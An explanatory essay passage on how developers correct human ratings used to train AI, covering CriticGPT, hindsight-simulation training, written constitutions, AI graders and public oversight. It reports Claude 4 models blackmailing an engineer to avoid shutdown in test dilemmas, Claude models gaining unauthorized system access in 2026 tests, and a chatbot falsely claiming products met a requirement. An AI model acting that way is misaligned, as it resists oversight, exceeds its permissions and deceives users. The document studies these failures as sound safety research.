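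The compromise works better if developers separate the two parts of a judgment before anyone corrects it. They could ask raters separately whether an answer is accurate and whether it is kind, then check the accuracy rating against tax law and leave the kindness rating alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a similar arrangement, with a separate reward model for each value and weights that depend on the context. Someone still has to choose between values when setting the weights, but other people can now see that choice and dispute it.

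### Revising rules and cases together

Courts have long experience with judgments that mix facts, rules and values. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI alignment has the same basic structure as jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases. Both are attempts to use general language to guide a powerful decision-maker through situations nobody foresaw.

In Caputo's simplified account, a judge starts with the rules in statutes or a constitution and then looks at precedents, the earlier cases that applied those rules and gradually made them more specific. If the precedents support more than one answer, the judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. The judge then gives reasons for the decision, which becomes a precedent for later cases.

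Caputo pairs two theories of law with two methods of alignment. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. Caputo connects this view with constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. Cass Sunstein emphasized reasoning by analogy between cases, which often lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Caputo connects this approach with case-based methods, which guide a model with decided examples. He argues that developers need a better account of how rules and cases should work together.

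A panel could apply this approach to the bakery guidelines, which required raters to be supportive and honest but didn't rank the two. It could decide the bakery case first, rather than rank the two in the abstract, and explain that honesty comes first when a user is about to risk their savings. It could then consider a child who shares a first poem, for whom the same ranking might seem harsh. The panel might limit the rule to decisions with serious consequences, then check that the narrower rule still gives the right answer for the bakery.

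This is close to reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments, but with a public record. Because of that record, a developer who wants to overrule raters has to explain why the current case differs from earlier ones, and raters who want deference have to accept a rule they would also apply elsewhere. Nobody has to decide in advance whether the original label reflected a factual mistake or a questionable value.

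Judges usually get their authority from a constitution or an election, explain their decisions in public and face appeals. An AI developer that writes the rules, picks the panel and decides the cases has no comparable check on its power. Precedent can also preserve mistakes, since it is partly meant to make judges follow some decisions they disagree with. Caputo accepts that jurisprudence has not settled whose values should guide a decision when the rules don't determine the answer.

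### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about how much decision-making people should eventually hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Supporters of this view say that, similarly, it makes sense for people to drive much less once the evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

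Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

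Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball had argued in an October lecture that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, and had urged his audience to reject that expectation.

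Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that efficiency did not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

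On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

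## How are human judgments corrected in practice, and does it work?

If a developer thinks the rater was wrong about the bakery plan, the mildest remedy is to give the rater more help and leave the choice to them. The developer can also ask again once the consequences are known or simulated, find a different rater, or drop the rating and have an AI grade the answers against written principles. The further a method moves from the original judgment, the more influence goes to whoever designs the help, the simulation or the principles. Earlier sections covered reversing labels, penalizing agreement and repairing tests, which change the training signal directly.

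### Showing raters what they missed

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in ChatGPT's code, so that raters would catch more of them. The difficulty was to tell a good critique from a merely plausible one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around it by planting errors:

1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
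2. The same contractor rates several critiques of the altered answer, knowing what a good critique should find.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

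McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

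The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% covers only answers the critic had faulted, and these may have been worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems the critic invented. Critics that list more problems catch more real bugs but also invent more, and the researchers do not know which balance is best for training. They did not train a model on the improved ratings. They also warn that a critic could push many labels in the same wrong direction, which might do more harm than the scattered mistakes it removed.

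More recent work suggests that raters benefit from an AI's evidence but not from its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web, quoted what it found, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Its verdicts matched those of more careful human raters 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary raters.

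On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 sentences. The table gives the raters' accuracy.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
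|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to follow them even when the AI was wrong. Google DeepMind researchers had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. As a precaution, reviewers in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, have to pick a label themselves instead of clicking to approve the one an AI judge suggests. They still see the suggestion first, so this may only reduce its influence.

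When raters were shown evidence, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy, up from 89.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practiced raters, the combination reached 90.3% without any help. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference in that round, and showing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works as raters improve.

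Reading the same critique can also make raters' scores more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected careless ratings or suppressed real differences of opinion, and four people are too few to tell which.

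### Asking after the consequences

Sometimes the information a rater needs doesn't exist yet. A user may rate encouraging advice highly today and regret it in a year. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the outcome, or after a simulated outcome if waiting would be too slow or harmful.

Their main test was a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. The researchers measured how well the purchase served the customer:

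- If the product meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.
- If it does not meet the requirement, the score is −1.
- If the customer buys nothing, the score is 0.

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 therefore scores 0.8. The researchers trained one model on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given once the customer knew whether the product was suitable. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and gave the ratings. In one example where no television had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained on later ratings told the customer that none did.

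The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two models.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two models equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that people can overlook a failure when they give an immediate rating, then recognize it minutes later. The case was easy, though, because the researchers gave each person a requirement and knew which products met it. The benefits outside shopping were uneven. On one set of tests, the average score for avoiding made-up claims was 0.50 with hindsight training and 0.43 with immediate ratings, while a sycophancy score, where lower is better, barely differed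 (0.67 and 0.70).

For the bakery, a developer would have to simulate a year of business. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to deceive. A chatbot can get a higher immediate rating by raising the user's hopes, but it can't influence a simulator that doesn't take its advice as input. The argument about deception is sound, but the chatbot could still learn to give bad advice from an inaccurate simulator. If too many simulated bakeries succeed, raters who see those outcomes will mistake praise for good advice.

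Someone also has to choose which consequences the rater sees. A rater who saw the bakery's accounts after a year would favor the critical answer, but a baker who lost money and was glad to have tried might still prefer the encouraging one.

### Choosing different raters

Developers can also look for raters who know more. The contractors who competed with CriticGPT sometimes missed bugs because they did not know a particular Python library, which a specialist might have known. In the Gemini fact-checking experiments, practice alone raised the accuracy of individual unassisted raters from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last.

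Adding more raters of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. In the first round of fact-checking, each sentence had five or six ratings on average, but majority voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. Raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Raters with different backgrounds might make fewer of the same mistakes, which is one reason to include speakers of African American English when labeling tweets in that dialect.

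Reviewers' attitudes toward AI, as well as their knowledge, can affect how they correct its work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels on tables of emissions data. Those with more negative views of AI corrected the labels more often, but also changed more labels that had been right. Recruiting only people who like AI could therefore reduce needless corrections but let more errors through.

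New raters may also bring different values. Suppose a developer replaces ordinary users with accountants, who prefer the answer that mentions payroll taxes. The accountants know more about taxes, but they may also value caution more than most people do. If the original raters would still choose the encouraging answer after learning about the taxes, the developer has mainly changed whose values the ratings reflect.

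### Replacing ratings with written principles

Constitutional AI moves further from the original judgments by having an AI grader apply written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 version, the grader replaced only the human ratings of harmlessness, and people still rated helpfulness. The model also used the principles to criticize and revise its own answers. Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of human ratings whose reasons were not recorded.

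The principles have since grown into long descriptions of how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and credits several Claude models as contributors. According to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it both in training on sample answers and in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new version as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think and not just what to do. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery, respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not undermine human oversight.

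OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI wants its models to give honest criticism when a user asks for feedback, and not to change their position on a factual question just to agree. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. A model that let the baker's lease offer lapse for the good of society would violate that limit. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

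Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to identify dangerous capabilities in the company's most advanced models. The risks it covers include that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and that a model could strategically distort people's beliefs or behavior at scale. Ordinary flattery, such as praise for one bad business plan, falls far short of the second risk, so the framework offers little guidance on it.

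Under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's principles, a model should mention the payroll taxes and leave the decision to the baker. How hard it should press the point is less clear. When training relies on written principles, the people who write them and the AI that interprets them settle that question for everyone, instead of the thousands of raters who would have settled it, well or badly, through their ratings.

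### Do principles carry over to new situations?

Anthropic has tested whether teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works better than showing it the behavior. The work began with the Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had behaved well, but this helped only a little.

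They then had the model write new answers under extra instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. In these answers, Claude explained why it would not misbehave. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Claude rewrote each answer in these conversations to fit the relevant part of its constitution.

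| Additional training | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas, with better reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Good advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data achieved this with one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas, although it resembled the test much less. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that this kind of training also makes the test less useful as a warning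 sign.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of reasons. The misbehavior rate was 19% without the final rewriting of the advice and about 1% with it, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways. The best set of extra instructions also told the model to leave final decisions to humans, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching it to defer.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure happened mainly because nearly all the relevant training data came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools to act with, so bad ratings may not have been the cause. Human preferences were a poor guide to situations where it did have tools. Choosing training examples with the preference model from RLHF worked even worse than choosing them with an instructed AI judge. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its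 training rewards cheating.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed on a limited set of tests that some training carries over much further than other training, while Lindsey was describing how such training tends to turn out.

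Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By May, Anthropic had applied the newer training methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods were probably not enough to prevent these incidents.

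AI can also design the corrections. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known failures, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer conversations. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could work without human judges because existing benchmarks measured their progress. But people wrote those benchmarks, and one that counted all encouragement as sycophancy would lead the agents to remove good encouragement too.

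### Do AI graders remove human error?

AI graders can have their own versions of human biases, although they don't get tired and may know about payroll taxes when a rater does not. When Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time after the researchers swapped the order of two answers. Padding an answer with repeated points fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model about 91% of the time and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. The evidence that models favored their own answers was inconclusive. Those models are long out of date, but the tests remain useful. A developer can largely cancel a preference for position by grading each pair in both orders. A preference for length is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. A preference for flattery is also harder to correct, and AI graders in an experiment described earlier favored flattery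 more than people did.

Using several AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had language models judge whether a source article supported a summary, and compared their answers with human labels. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet none of the language models matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time, and a smaller model trained for this task did better.

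These figures imply a large overlap in the two models' errors. Each departed from the human label on at least 26% of the summaries, and they disagreed with each other on only 11%. Since there were just two possible answers, one of the models must have matched the label whenever they disagreed. Therefore:

share where both depart from the label ≥ (26% + 26% − 11%) / 2 ≈ 20%

If the models' errors had been independent, the share would have been about 7 or 8%. The human raters often disagreed, so some of the labels may have been wrong and the models right in some of these cases. But a developer who took the models' 89% agreement as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled.

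The same problem limits sending people only the cases where an AI is unsure. In the Gemini fact-checking data, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, so people would not have reviewed the other 125 or so. A developer could find such errors by also having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, similarly argues that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and reward hacking as it depends less on independent evidence. If a model and its grader adapt to each other, the scores can rise while performance by any outside standard stagnates or falls. An AI grader therefore removes some human errors and passes on others, and a developer can't tell which errors it has passed on without a check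 that doesn't come from a similar model.

### Who authorizes a correction?

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves. They have the data and can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But they also have a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders may never learn about a correction.

Public input is one alternative. In 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The resulting set overlapped with Anthropic's principles by about half and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained one model on each set, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and performed about as well in language and mathematics. In 2025, OpenAI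 asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its Model Spec, and revised some passages of that document.

Exercises like these can help decide how candid a chatbot should be with a hopeful baker, but they are a poor way to establish whether employers owe payroll taxes, since the public may share the rater's ignorance. The company also keeps a good deal of control, because it chooses whom to ask, turns their statements into principles and decides whether to use them. Participants from one country have no obvious authority over users in another, which is part of the wider legitimacy problem discussed in the previous section.

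Disclosure gives outsiders less power than a vote, but it lets them object. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company released its behavior rules into the public domain, so anyone can copy or adapt them. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic published some of the changes it had made and said it planned an independent review with METR. However, publishing the rules does not reveal which ratings a developer discarded or why.

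For that, outsiders would need a record of the correction itself. Suppose that 50 raters compared the two bakery answers and all of them chose the one that praised the plan. The developer told them about the payroll taxes and asked again, and 40 switched. A useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Contents in the bakery case |
|---|---|
| Original judgment | The request, both answers, all 50 votes and the guidelines the raters had |
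| Alleged flaw | Ignorance of a fact |
| Evidence | The exact wording of the note about taxes, and the 40 changed votes |
| Correction | The new votes replace the old ones for those 40 raters. The other 10 votes stand. |
| Decision | Who approved the correction, who objected, and what interest the developer had in the result |
| Effect | The model's behavior before and after, including on tests that nobody used to design the correction |
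| Appeal | Where to object, who will hear the objection, and how to restore the old labels |

The note's wording matters because a critic might argue that it exaggerated the taxes or left out the user's savings. The 10 unchanged votes also matter, since they may reflect those raters' values. If the record kept only the majority's new choice, nobody could later argue that the developer had overruled those raters instead of informing them.

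A developer can't publish private conversations, but it could publish how many corrections it made for each kind of flaw and let an independent auditor see the full records. The auditor could check the facts if most corrections cited a missing fact, but if most cited "poor judgment" with no further evidence, the developer would have to explain why its own judgment was better.
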